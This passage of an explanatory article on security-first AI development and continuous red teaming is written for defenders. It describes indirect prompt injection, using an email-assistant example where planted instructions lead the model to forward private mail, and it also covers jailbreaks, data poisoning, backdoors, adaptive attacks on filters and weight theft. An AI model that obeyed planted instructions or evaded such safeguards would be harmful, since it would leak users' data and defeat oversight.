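# Security-first development and continuous red teaming for AI developers

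## What do security-first development and continuous red teaming mean?

Security-first development means letting safety and security requirements shape an AI system's data, training, architecture and infrastructure from the start. Continuous red teaming means repeatedly attacking one's own AI system, before and after release, fixing the weaknesses found, and then looking for new attacks on the repaired version. Developers apply both mostly to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to agents, which are language models that can act through software tools.

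Both ideas come from computer security. Software engineers call a product secure by design when its structure rules out whole classes of flaw, so they don't have to be patched one at a time. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI developers to follow the same principle, according to a roadmap quoted by TechTarget. A related phrase, "shift left", means doing safety and security work earlier in development, with development drawn as a line from left to right. The think tank IAPS (2024) recommended this for AI developers in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency.

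The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. One-off testing is a single, time-limited round of red teaming, usually just before release. Continuous red teaming requires regular rounds that each include a search for new attacks, so running the same list of attacks every month is not enough.

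### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's unread messages. The assistant has one tool that fetches mail and another that can send it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on the company's Gemini models, describes how a stranger could exploit this by sending the user an email with instructions planted in it. The assistant fetches that email along with the others, and the model follows the instructions and forwards private mail to the stranger. The user has done nothing unusual. The attack is possible because current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should follow, from data, which they should only read.

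This is an indirect prompt injection, because the malicious instructions are in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious input. A jailbreak is a direct injection that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A user who coaxes the assistant into writing a fraudulent email has jailbroken it, whereas in the stranger's attack the user is the victim. Training a model to refuse harmful content is not enough to prevent the stranger's attack, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. As Shi and colleagues point out, even a model with flawless content safety could carry it out for the wrong person.

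### Safety, security and the two senses of "security-first"

The same report distinguishes safety from security, which people often conflate. Safety means that a model's outputs fit its developer's intended values and avoid harmful content, typically with no outside attacker involved. Security means protecting the model from deliberate manipulation. Safety work therefore looks at normal operating conditions, while security work looks at the worst an adversary can bring about. Shi and colleagues use a battery as an example. How often it fails dramatically is a safety property, and how easily somebody can make it fail from a distance is a security property. Similarly, an assistant has a safety problem if it mistakenly sends a confidential file to the wrong colleague, and a security problem if it sends the file to a stranger who planted an instruction.

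The line between security and safety is not always clear. The Gemini report acknowledges that in the worst case the adversary could be the model itself, if its goals diverge from the user's. An article in the trade publication SecurityBrief treats security as the part of safety that assumes an intelligent attacker.

Writers use "security-first" in a narrow and a broad sense, which follow this split. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, uses the narrow sense, which means protecting data, models and the pipelines that connect them against manipulation and unauthorised access. She argues that everything else depends on this protection, since an attacker who can tamper with a well-behaved model can undo its good behaviour. She works at a security company as well as at Berkeley, and the paper argues for a position without testing it. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from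 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stays close to the narrow sense and draws its recommendations loosely from secure by design.

In the broad sense, security-first development makes safety as a whole a design priority. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) describes a "safety-forward" approach, in which developers of the most powerful systems make a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe and secure, at the design stage, before development begins. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) calls for "safe-by-design" systems built from first principles and acknowledges that this might slow progress. The broad sense includes the narrow one but covers much more. Vetted data and locked-down servers contribute a good deal to Tallam's version, but they don't ensure that the email assistant will send a confidential file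 to the right person.

### Attackers, scores and layers

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the email assistant, Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a private item, such as a passport number, that appears in the user's conversation with the assistant. The attacker cannot change the user's request but can put text where the assistant will read it. The attacker may guess that the user will ask for a summary, but does not know the passport number. A threat model also specifies how much access the attacker has to the model itself. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's output. Gray-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the probabilities behind the output. White-box access, which Tallam treats as the worst case, covers everything, including the model's parameters and training data. A defence that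 holds against an outsider may fail against someone with a copy of the model, so a claim that a system is secure needs to specify the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and it depends heavily on what the tester counts. In the Gemini tests, a conversation scores 1 if the model actually calls the sending tool with the private item addressed to the attacker. Otherwise it scores 0, even if the model writes text that looks like such a call. The testers try the attacker's best single message on 500 conversations not used to tune it, and the rate is the average score. A rate of 20% would mean that this one message, unchanged, had extracted the private item in 100 of those conversations. Other testers count goals, and score a goal as reached if any one of many attempts works. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once per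 goal, the success rate is 10% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by goal.

Tests also differ in whether the attacks can change. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks that testers reuse. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the specific defence being tested. If the developer of the email assistant adds a filter for suspicious messages, a static set shows whether the filter catches the messages already on the list. An adaptive attacker studies the filter's decisions and keeps rewriting messages to get past it. Real attackers can do this, which is why the Gemini team built its evaluation around adaptive attacks.

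Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards, arranged so that the failure of one does not cause harm by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) aims for layers that, when one fails, help prevent harm, limit its consequences or raise an alert. IAPS asks for measures that fail independently, so that a common cause cannot defeat several layers at once. Two filters built on the same language model may well share a blind spot. It is better to combine a filter with a rule that the user must approve every outgoing message. A message that gets past the filter then still needs a person's approval, although that person may approve it without reading it.

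### What the two practices require, from data to daily use

At the data stage, security-first development means recording where each batch of training text came from and who could have altered it. This helps guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. The developer of the email assistant must also decide whether to train on customers' real mail, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct private training data from a model's outputs. A red team at this stage tries to get doctored samples past the developer's checks.

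During training, the developer teaches the model to resist planted instructions as well as to write good summaries. The training data can include emails that contain instructions, paired with the response the developer wants, which is to summarise the message, perhaps warn the user, and send nothing. In adversarial training, red teamers attack intermediate versions of the model, and the developer trains the next version on the attacks that worked. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the general cycle, in which developers train the model towards human preferences, red-team it, then repeat the training on the prompts that exposed a failure. Developers can run the cycle several times before and after release, though Spelda and Stritecky note that they usually run it before.

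Security-first development differs most from patching in its approach to architecture. According to the Gemini report, the attack is fundamentally possible because the assistant can both read outside material and act on the world. A developer can limit that combination without improving the model. For example, the assistant might have no sending tool, be able only to save drafts, or lose the ability to send once it has read mail from an unknown address. Each limit makes the assistant somewhat less convenient. The limits are still worthwhile because, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains, many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw. The paper recommends designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model, and holds that proper controls can make a secure system out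 of insecure components. The red team's job is then to attack those controls, for example by testing whether a planted message can get approved or whether the calendar tool offers another way to send out the same data.

Security-first development requires evidence of security before a release can go ahead. OpenAI, for instance, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before outsiders can use it. One-off testing would take place only before release. Under continuous red teaming, the developer checks that every new version withstands a regression suite of past successful attacks, then commissions new attacks on the whole product, including its filters and approval steps.

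Once people are using the assistant, the developer needs logs of what it sent and why, a channel for outsiders to report flaws, and a quick way to switch off the sending tool. The red team keeps testing because the model gets updates, the product gains new tools and attackers learn. Google DeepMind runs its attack suite continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. An attack that succeeds against the current version goes into the regression suite and the next round of training.

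### From war games to language models

Red teaming takes its name from a Prussian war game. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented the tabletop game to the king in 1812, and the army officially adopted his son's improved version in 1824. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the game's pieces, which were blue for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures around the September 11 attacks and the war in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. In this tradition, red teaming was largely a way to counter groupthink.

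Computer security used the term more literally. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified systems, and in a 1997 exercise one of its teams staged mock cyber attacks on the Department of Defense. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that mislead older machine-learning models, and later widened its scope. Red teaming of language models became prominent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public exercise up to that time. By July 2026 models could also carry out the attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models over many rounds,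 in simulated settings that included email, while those models trained to resist it. Cyber and AI red teaming have not fully merged. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, in which no cyber team attacked an AI component and the AI teams reported none of the usual reconnaissance of the surrounding software.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone committed to it, and that AI companies that test what they have already built miss that purpose. They divide a system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and give the red team work in each. At inception, the team would ask whether the email assistant needs AI at all, how an adversary might exploit it, and what it must never be able to do. At the design stage, it would ask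 how the components could interact unexpectedly and whether users will come to rely on the assistant too much. At the data stage, it would look for poisoned or unrepresentative samples. During development, it would examine outside code libraries, any of which an attacker may have compromised, and at deployment it would check whether a failed update can be rolled back safely. During maintenance, it would watch for slow changes in behaviour and for alarms so frequent that staff stop reading them. At retirement, it would ask what private mail survives in the backups and which other systems still depend on the assistant.

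Their history is a little selective. They say the National Security Agency's teams assessed systems that already existed, so there is precedent for testing finished systems too. They also offer no measurements showing that asking questions at the start of a project catches more problems than attacking a working product, and they admit that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. But their account shows how much the two practices overlap, since a red team that challenges the decision to give the assistant a sending tool is already doing security-first development.

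The case for the practices still rests on two separate claims. The first is that safeguards which shape a system from the beginning hold better, or cost less, than safeguards added to a finished one. Testing this requires comparing similar systems whose developers began the safety work at different times. The second is that repeated testing works better than a single test. For that to be true, later rounds must find serious flaws that the first round missed, and the repairs must withstand attacks nobody had tried before. Either claim could be true without the other. A developer might design the email assistant with great care and test it once, or add a filter to a careless design and attack it every week for years. If the attack success rate fell from week to week in the second case, that would be evidence for repeated testing, but almost no evidence about whether the developer should have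 started with a different design.

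## Why design for safety from the start instead of adding it later?

The case for settling safety and security early, before there is a product to protect, has four premises:

- Early choices limit what later safeguards can do.
- A patch closes one hole, while a change of design can close a whole class of holes.
- Some steps are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights or losing them to a thief.
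- Pressure to ship grows as release approaches, and it squeezes whatever safety work is still to do.

Advocates often add that late fixes cost many times more than early ones. This is probably their best-known argument, and it has the weakest evidence. Software engineers have debated these arguments for fifty years, and their findings support some much better than others.

### Early choices decide where a safeguard can go

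Suppose the developer of the email assistant gives the model direct access to the whole mailbox. A safeguard added a year later can only read the model's output and guess which actions the user wanted. If every action had to pass through a separate permission-checking program from the start, the developer could add a rule to that program instead.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for this kind of protection. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer saw in Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders worked hard on security. The right-hand column applies the principles to the email assistant.

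| Principle | Meaning | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective parts small and simple | The permission check is a short program that a person can read line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | The assistant can write only to addresses the user has approved |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The check covers calendar invitations and automatic replies too |
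| Open design | Don't rely on the attacker's ignorance | The check still works when the attacker knows its rules |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | The model drafts a message and the user approves it |
| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job needs | The assistant has no sending tool while it summarizes |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Customers' assistants have no common memory |
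| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Approval requests are rare and short enough that people read them |

Complete mediation is probably the hardest of these to add late. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that it forces a system-wide view, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. If forty components of a finished product already read the mailbox directly, developers have to find and reroute all forty. They may not notice if they miss one, because ordinary users don't try improper routes.

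Saltzer and Schroeder based the principles on experience and did not compare systems built with and without them. They called the principles warnings, not absolute rules. They reported that penetration exercises had found ways into many different general-purpose systems, and that flaws turned up even where security had been an important design objective. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege and separation of privilege became standard, while simplicity and complete mediation were not widely adopted. So the industry largely did without the principle that most needs an early start. That may be why it patches so much, but it has still built useful products.

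Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), a summary of research on software faults, gives more direct support. It names two major sources of avoidable rework, which are hasty requirements and design for the normal case only. In the second, accommodating abnormal cases late breaks the architecture, the design and the code. An attack is an abnormal case. The paper also reports that good architecture keeps most fixes inside small, self-contained modules, even in large critical systems. On this evidence, a developer needs to start with a structure that leaves room for safeguards, but can add some of them later.

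### A design change can close a class of flaws

Microsoft made the best-known attempt to change how a whole company builds software. In January 2002, after a run of damaging worms, Bill Gates told staff in a memo on Trustworthy Computing to choose security whenever it competed with new features. Microsoft then halted much of its Windows development for security training and code review, and in 2004 it made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory. Under this process, teams model threats during design, use approved tools and avoid dangerous functions while coding, test for security, pass a final review before release, and plan how to respond to flaws.

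Microsoft reported fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 than for Windows 2000 over comparable periods after release. The comparison favours the new process but doesn't show which change helped, since Microsoft changed its training, tools, reviews and default settings at about the same time. At least one of the changes protected against a whole class of flaws. Windows Server 2003 no longer installed its web server by default, so a flaw in the web server, known or unknown, could not expose a machine unless someone had chosen to install it.

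Google's experience with Android shows the effect of a single design choice more clearly. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often use it to take control. C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these flaws, while Rust, a newer language, catches most of them before the program can run. Google began writing new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages but left most of the old code in place.

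Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, according to earlier Google figures reported by the security vendor ThreatDown. The yearly count was below 50 by the time of Google's 2024 disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's own account, reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The count fell by more than three quarters, so the share fell not only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

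Vander Stoep also claims that Rust code has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line. Google had found one such flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and caught it before public release. This gives 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. This comparison needs more caution, because one more discovery would double the Rust figure and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. Still, the gap is too wide for such corrections to close.

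The single flaw also shows that Google still needed defence in depth after changing the design. About 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language otherwise forbids, so Rust does not completely rule out this class of flaw. This one would have let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. A separate safeguard, Android's hardened memory allocator, made it impossible to exploit and caused a visible crash instead of silent memory corruption.

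Android is good evidence that changing the design works better than patching one flaw at a time, but weaker evidence for doing everything at the beginning, because it had been on sale for a decade before the shift. Google got most of the benefit by changing how it wrote new code. A developer who has already shipped a carelessly designed email assistant could similarly require every new tool to go through the permission check.

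### Some steps are irreversible

Software companies can rely on patching because they can usually deliver the patch. AI developers lose that ability when someone else gets a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, ignore the developer's updates, and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer's filters, logs and off switch don't apply to that copy because they run on the developer's servers.

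Saltzer and Schroeder note that if a thief copies a tactical plan and the owner finds out, the owner can draw up a different plan and make the stolen one worthless. A company can likewise cancel a leaked password. But it cannot make stolen weights stop working by training a new model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), examines how developers could prevent the theft of model weights. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing or coercing employees. It also describes five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs up to the best-resourced states. Among other measures, it recommends keeping the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which staff and programs use the model. According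 to the report, nobody can yet reach the highest level, and doing so would take years and help from governments.

There is little public record of stolen frontier weights, so the report relies on expert judgment and on attacks against other kinds of target. But its point about timing doesn't depend on the exact number of attack routes. If protection takes years to build and training takes months, a developer who starts building protection once the model exists will have a valuable model it can't yet protect. Restricting access early is also easier than taking it away from researchers who have arranged their work around it.

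Irreversibility is a strong argument for early safety design when a developer publishes its model's weights or loses control of them, or when a model does harm before anyone notices. But a company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it, retrain it or put a new filter in front of it, so irreversibility is no reason to settle every detail of a hosted chatbot in advance.

Developers can undo some mistakes only at great expense. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that training on data without permission may force a company to retrain a model or retire it. Removing a backdoor, a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, can also require full retraining if the altered component is essential to how the model works.

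### Pressure grows as release approaches

When a developer finds a safety problem a week before launch, fixing it may mean missing a date that customers, investors and colleagues already expect. NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), prepared by the research institute RTI, notes that a late product can lose any chance of earning revenue, and that this lost opportunity can be as damaging as a failure after release. A team that finds the same problem at the design stage has more room to change its plans.

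Government agencies apply this reasoning to AI. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (Claire W, 2023), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that security often becomes secondary when development moves fast. The centre's launch statement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (2023), repeats a warning from Lindy Cameron, then its head, about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems. Neither source provides measurements. The Microsoft memo does suggest that staff were not already putting security first, since leaders would otherwise rarely need to tell them to.

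The premise seems plausible, but starting early is only one response to it. A company could instead give a safety team the power to delay a launch. Early work may also suffer from pressure if managers expect to revisit safety requirements once the product exists.

### Do late fixes really cost a hundred times more?

Many writers would start with cost. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a 1988 paper by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio, which reported that correcting a requirements fault in the field could cost 50 to 200 times as much as correcting it near its origin. Boehm and Basili write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it earlier. They added "often" when they updated their list because the ratio for small, noncritical systems is more like 5 to 1.

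Much of the NIST study is not independent confirmation. One table illustrates the cost of repairing an early mistake rising from 1 unit at the design stage to 30 units after release, but it is labeled "Example Only". Another reproduces older results from a 1976 paper by Boehm and a 1995 study by Walter Baziuk of the telecoms company Nortel. The Baziuk column reaches 470 to 880 times the original cost once the product is in use. To get a starting value for that column, the NIST study had to assume that a repair at the requirements stage costs about as much as the return of a hardware card. The study also collected its own data by surveying developers in two industries about the hours they spent on repairs.

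Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. They found only nine sources with evidence from real projects, and the underlying data for most of them was no longer accessible. One NASA paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one was based on real projects and several were invented examples.

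They then tested what they call the delayed issue effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which has developers log their working time by the minute and record when each fault entered the product and when it was removed. The researchers divided the total time of each review or test session by the number of faults it removed. They then compared faults that had entered at the same stage but survived for different lengths of time. They set a strict threshold for the effect, requiring a later repair to take longer than the repairs at all earlier stages added together.

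They found no consistent increase in the time needed to resolve faults at later stages. A typical design fault took 11 minutes to resolve in design review and 13 in system testing. For requirements faults, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 33 in integration testing, then fell to 24 in system testing, but the times varied so widely that these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant rise was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes in the requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, times did not rise sharply at later stages.

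This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it does not show that late security repairs are cheap. The data stop before delivery, so they exclude the stage where the factor of 100 is supposed to apply. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep increases well before delivery, which should have appeared in these data. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months. Around a quarter of the repairs concerned documentation, and the analysis ignores how serious each fault was. The teams had also chosen a method that aims to remove risk early, so they may have avoided the mistakes that are expensive to correct late. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a large system's architecture may still be too expensive to change.

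That exception matters most for security-first development. Replacing a mistaken rule in the email assistant's permission check may take about as long in June as in January, but adding the check to a product that was never designed for one is an architectural change, which the study did not measure. The study also counted only developers' time, and after a breach much of the harm falls on the people whose mail the attacker has read. These are better arguments for early safety work than the factor of 100.

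### Objections and replies

Critics of early design can point out that nobody can foresee the threats. This is especially true of AI models, whose abilities often surprise their developers. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a secure system must prevent every unauthorized use, and that proving it does would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

Their answer was to refuse by default. If a list of permitted actions omits something legitimate, a user soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets something harmful through and may go unnoticed. The developer of the email assistant therefore needn't predict what a stranger will write if the assistant can send mail only to approved addresses. Refusing by default works well where a system acts through a limited number of channels. It works less well for harm in the model's ordinary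 text, because there is no short list of acceptable sentences. Boehm and Basili also caution that developers of interactive systems discover some requirements only by building prototypes, so an early design has to leave room for revision or it may protect against the wrong things.

Vander Stoep's figures for Rust are evidence against the objection that early controls slow useful work. He grants that security improvements have historically meant more process, slower performance or delayed features. But compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Google also has to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison is fairer than most because it covers Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. However, they didn't choose languages at random, and some kinds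 of component may be easier to write in Rust.

Rust is also a favourable case because programmers already want to avoid the errors it blocks. A rule against sending mail to new addresses, by contrast, blocks legitimate messages along with malicious ones, and practice doesn't change that. For software in general, Boehm and Basili give a less favourable estimate. Highly dependable code costs about 50% more per instruction to write but less to maintain, so its lifetime cost is about the same as that of ordinary code if maintenance makes up 70% of the total. Whether an AI developer sees the same return depends on how long a model stays in use. A company that replaces its models every few months may never recover what it spends on securing one, although it can reuse a permission check or a locked-down server for the next.

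The strongest objection is that developers learn most from gradual release. According to the NIST study, even after substantial testing, developers don't know how their products will perform until people use them in real situations. Users bring purposes, languages and mistakes that no design team would think of. A company that waits for a complete design may spend years guarding against imagined problems and learn nothing about actual ones. On this view, it is better to release a modest system to a few people, watch what happens, fix it and then widen access. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four sizes of the model between February and November, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases.

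Gradual release and early design are largely compatible. A developer can learn from a limited release only if there are logs to study, and can limit damage only if it can narrow access again, so logging and access controls must be in place before the first user arrives. Narrowing access is difficult when weights are published in stages. If a GPT-2 release had gone badly, OpenAI could have held back the next size but could not have recalled the weights it had already published. The case for learning in use is strong for a hosted email assistant, whose mistakes are mostly small and visible. It is much weaker for rare and severe harms, because months of use without incident is weak evidence that they won't happen, and the first clear warning may be the disaster itself. People who disagree about gradual release often disagree about which of these kinds of harm they face.

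### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Programmers can fix a fault in ordinary software by finding and replacing the lines that cause it. A model's behaviour comes from training, which, as Google's primer explains, adjusts the weights until the model's predictions closely match the desired outcomes. When the email assistant follows a stranger's instruction, there is no particular line to delete. Developers also have no counterpart to the Rust compiler, which can reject a whole class of memory errors before a program runs. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protective mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, and a model with billions of weights is far too large for that.

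Early choices may constrain an AI developer more than a programmer, since the training data influence everything that follows and starting over is very expensive. But fine-tuning weakens the presumption that late changes are superficial. It continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often leaving most of the weights alone, and lets developers change a model's behaviour late and fairly cheaply. Few large programs allow such a broad change in behaviour at the end of a project.

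It is also hard to tell a patch from a design change. A developer who trains the assistant on a hundred emails containing planted instructions may teach it to distrust instructions in emails generally, or only to recognize emails that resemble those hundred. The training looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to test the assistant on new attacks to find out which it learned.

The evidence from software therefore applies most directly to the parts of an AI system that people still write, such as the permission check, the sending tool and the software on the servers that hold the weights. It is reasonable to guess that it also applies to the learned part, but only experiments on models can check that.

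## Do safeguards built into an AI system hold better than ones added afterwards?

Some built-in safeguards do hold better. If ordinary software limits what an agent can do with text from an untrusted source, the limit holds even when the text fools the model. Dangerous facts are also much harder to extract from a model that never learned them than from one that was later trained to withhold them. The evidence on behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses requests, is more mixed. Adding safety material to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, seems to make good behaviour more durable, but it may not matter much whether developers add it early or late in that stage.

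### Keeping a stranger's text away from the plan

In the simplest version of the email assistant, the model that reads a stranger's email also decides which tool to use next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, proposes a structure called CaMeL that separates these two jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) treats CaMeL as an example of the code-then-execute pattern, in which a model turns the user's request into a short computer program before anything reads the outside data.

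If the user asks for a summary of the day's unread mail, a system of this kind could work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program that fetches the unread messages, has a second model summarize them, and shows the user the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It passes the messages to the second model, which has no tools and can only return text.
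3. The software stores that text under a name, such as "summary". The planning model can use the name in its program but never reads the text itself.
4. The software shows the summary to the user, and the program ends.

If one of the messages tells the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger, the second model may well try to obey, but it has no sending tool, and the program contains no sending step. At most, the stranger can cause a false or misleading summary. The protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but it requires the user's request to be clean, so it fails if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

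The protection is also weaker when the user asks the assistant to send something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example request "send today's schedule to my boss". The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails them to the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a second email to the program, but it can change what the boss reads. Replying to a stranger is riskier, because if the stranger is an attacker, they will receive the reply and may get the assistant to hide private information in it.

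A program at least makes such problems easier to check for. Each value has a name, so software can trace it from its source message to the tool that uses it, and apply a rule before the tool runs. For the email assistant, one rule might require the user's approval before anything from their other mail goes to an outside address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that making the flow of data explicit, as CaMeL does, could also make human approval more efficient and effective.

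Someone has to write these rules and revise them whenever the assistant gains a tool. No setting suits everybody, because a rule strict enough to stop the reply to the stranger would interrupt a salesperson who writes to new customers all day.

### What other designs allow, and what they cost

Code-then-execute is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

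| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action that is already on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
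| Dual model | The model with tools never reads outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside data | Corrupt text that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the answer |

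The safest designs lose the most functionality. An email assistant that only picks actions from a list is immune to instructions planted in emails because it never reads them, but this also means it can't summarize them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find a similar problem with an agent that answers questions from a company database. If the model can't see what its query returned, it can't judge whether the result answers the question or try a better query.

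They expect the email assistant to lose much less, because they think the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on what a message contains, so it can plan its actions before reading the messages. This is convincing for summaries and holiday notices, but less so for a request like "deal with the invoices in my inbox", where the right next step may depend on each invoice. The assistant would need a program with many branches, or have to ask the user for a new instruction.

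Another option is to ask the user to approve every message. This fits the email assistant fairly well, since users expect to check what goes out in their name. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that review is much harder by voice or on a watch, and that even a careful reader may miss data hidden in the text. They recommend asking users to confirm sensitive actions in addition to using the patterns.

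They assessed the email designs by reasoning and report no attack success rates. Some of them also worked on CaMeL, so they are not neutral about it. These limitations matter less than usual for the central security claim. If the program has no sending step and the software runs it correctly, no message can make it send mail, however it is worded. A filter or a trained model offers no comparable guarantee, because tests cover only the attacks somebody tried. Measurement matters more for usefulness, including how often the planning model writes a program that does what the user meant and how often a rule blocks something legitimate.

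### Why prompt injection may never go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the user's input separately from the command, so that the database can never treat it as an instruction.

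That remedy isn't available for a language model, which receives a single stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can label some of the text as data or train the model to prioritize its real instructions, and David C expects such measures to make attacks harder. But he concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and he warns against products that claim to stop it.

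He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. He therefore wants developers to put the limits in ordinary software. To set how tight they should be, he passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing. The email assistant would lose its sending tool while it reads a stranger's mail.

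David C also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

His prediction is about current models, and someone may yet build one that keeps instructions and data apart. The practical advice would still be sound if models improved without achieving that separation. Suppose an assistant followed the instructions in only one malicious email in a thousand. That failure rate would be too high for an assistant with access to a mailbox containing passport numbers, because a stranger can send a thousand emails, but it might be adequate for one that can only save drafts.

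The history of the older attack also supports starting early. According to David C, it was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. He fears that companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way.

### Safety training that stops after the first few words

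Developers usually teach a model to refuse in post-training, the shorter stages of training that follow pretraining. Research in 2024 gave good reason to think that this protection was rather shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Gemma and Llama-2 with and without safety training, and found that the training often had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply.

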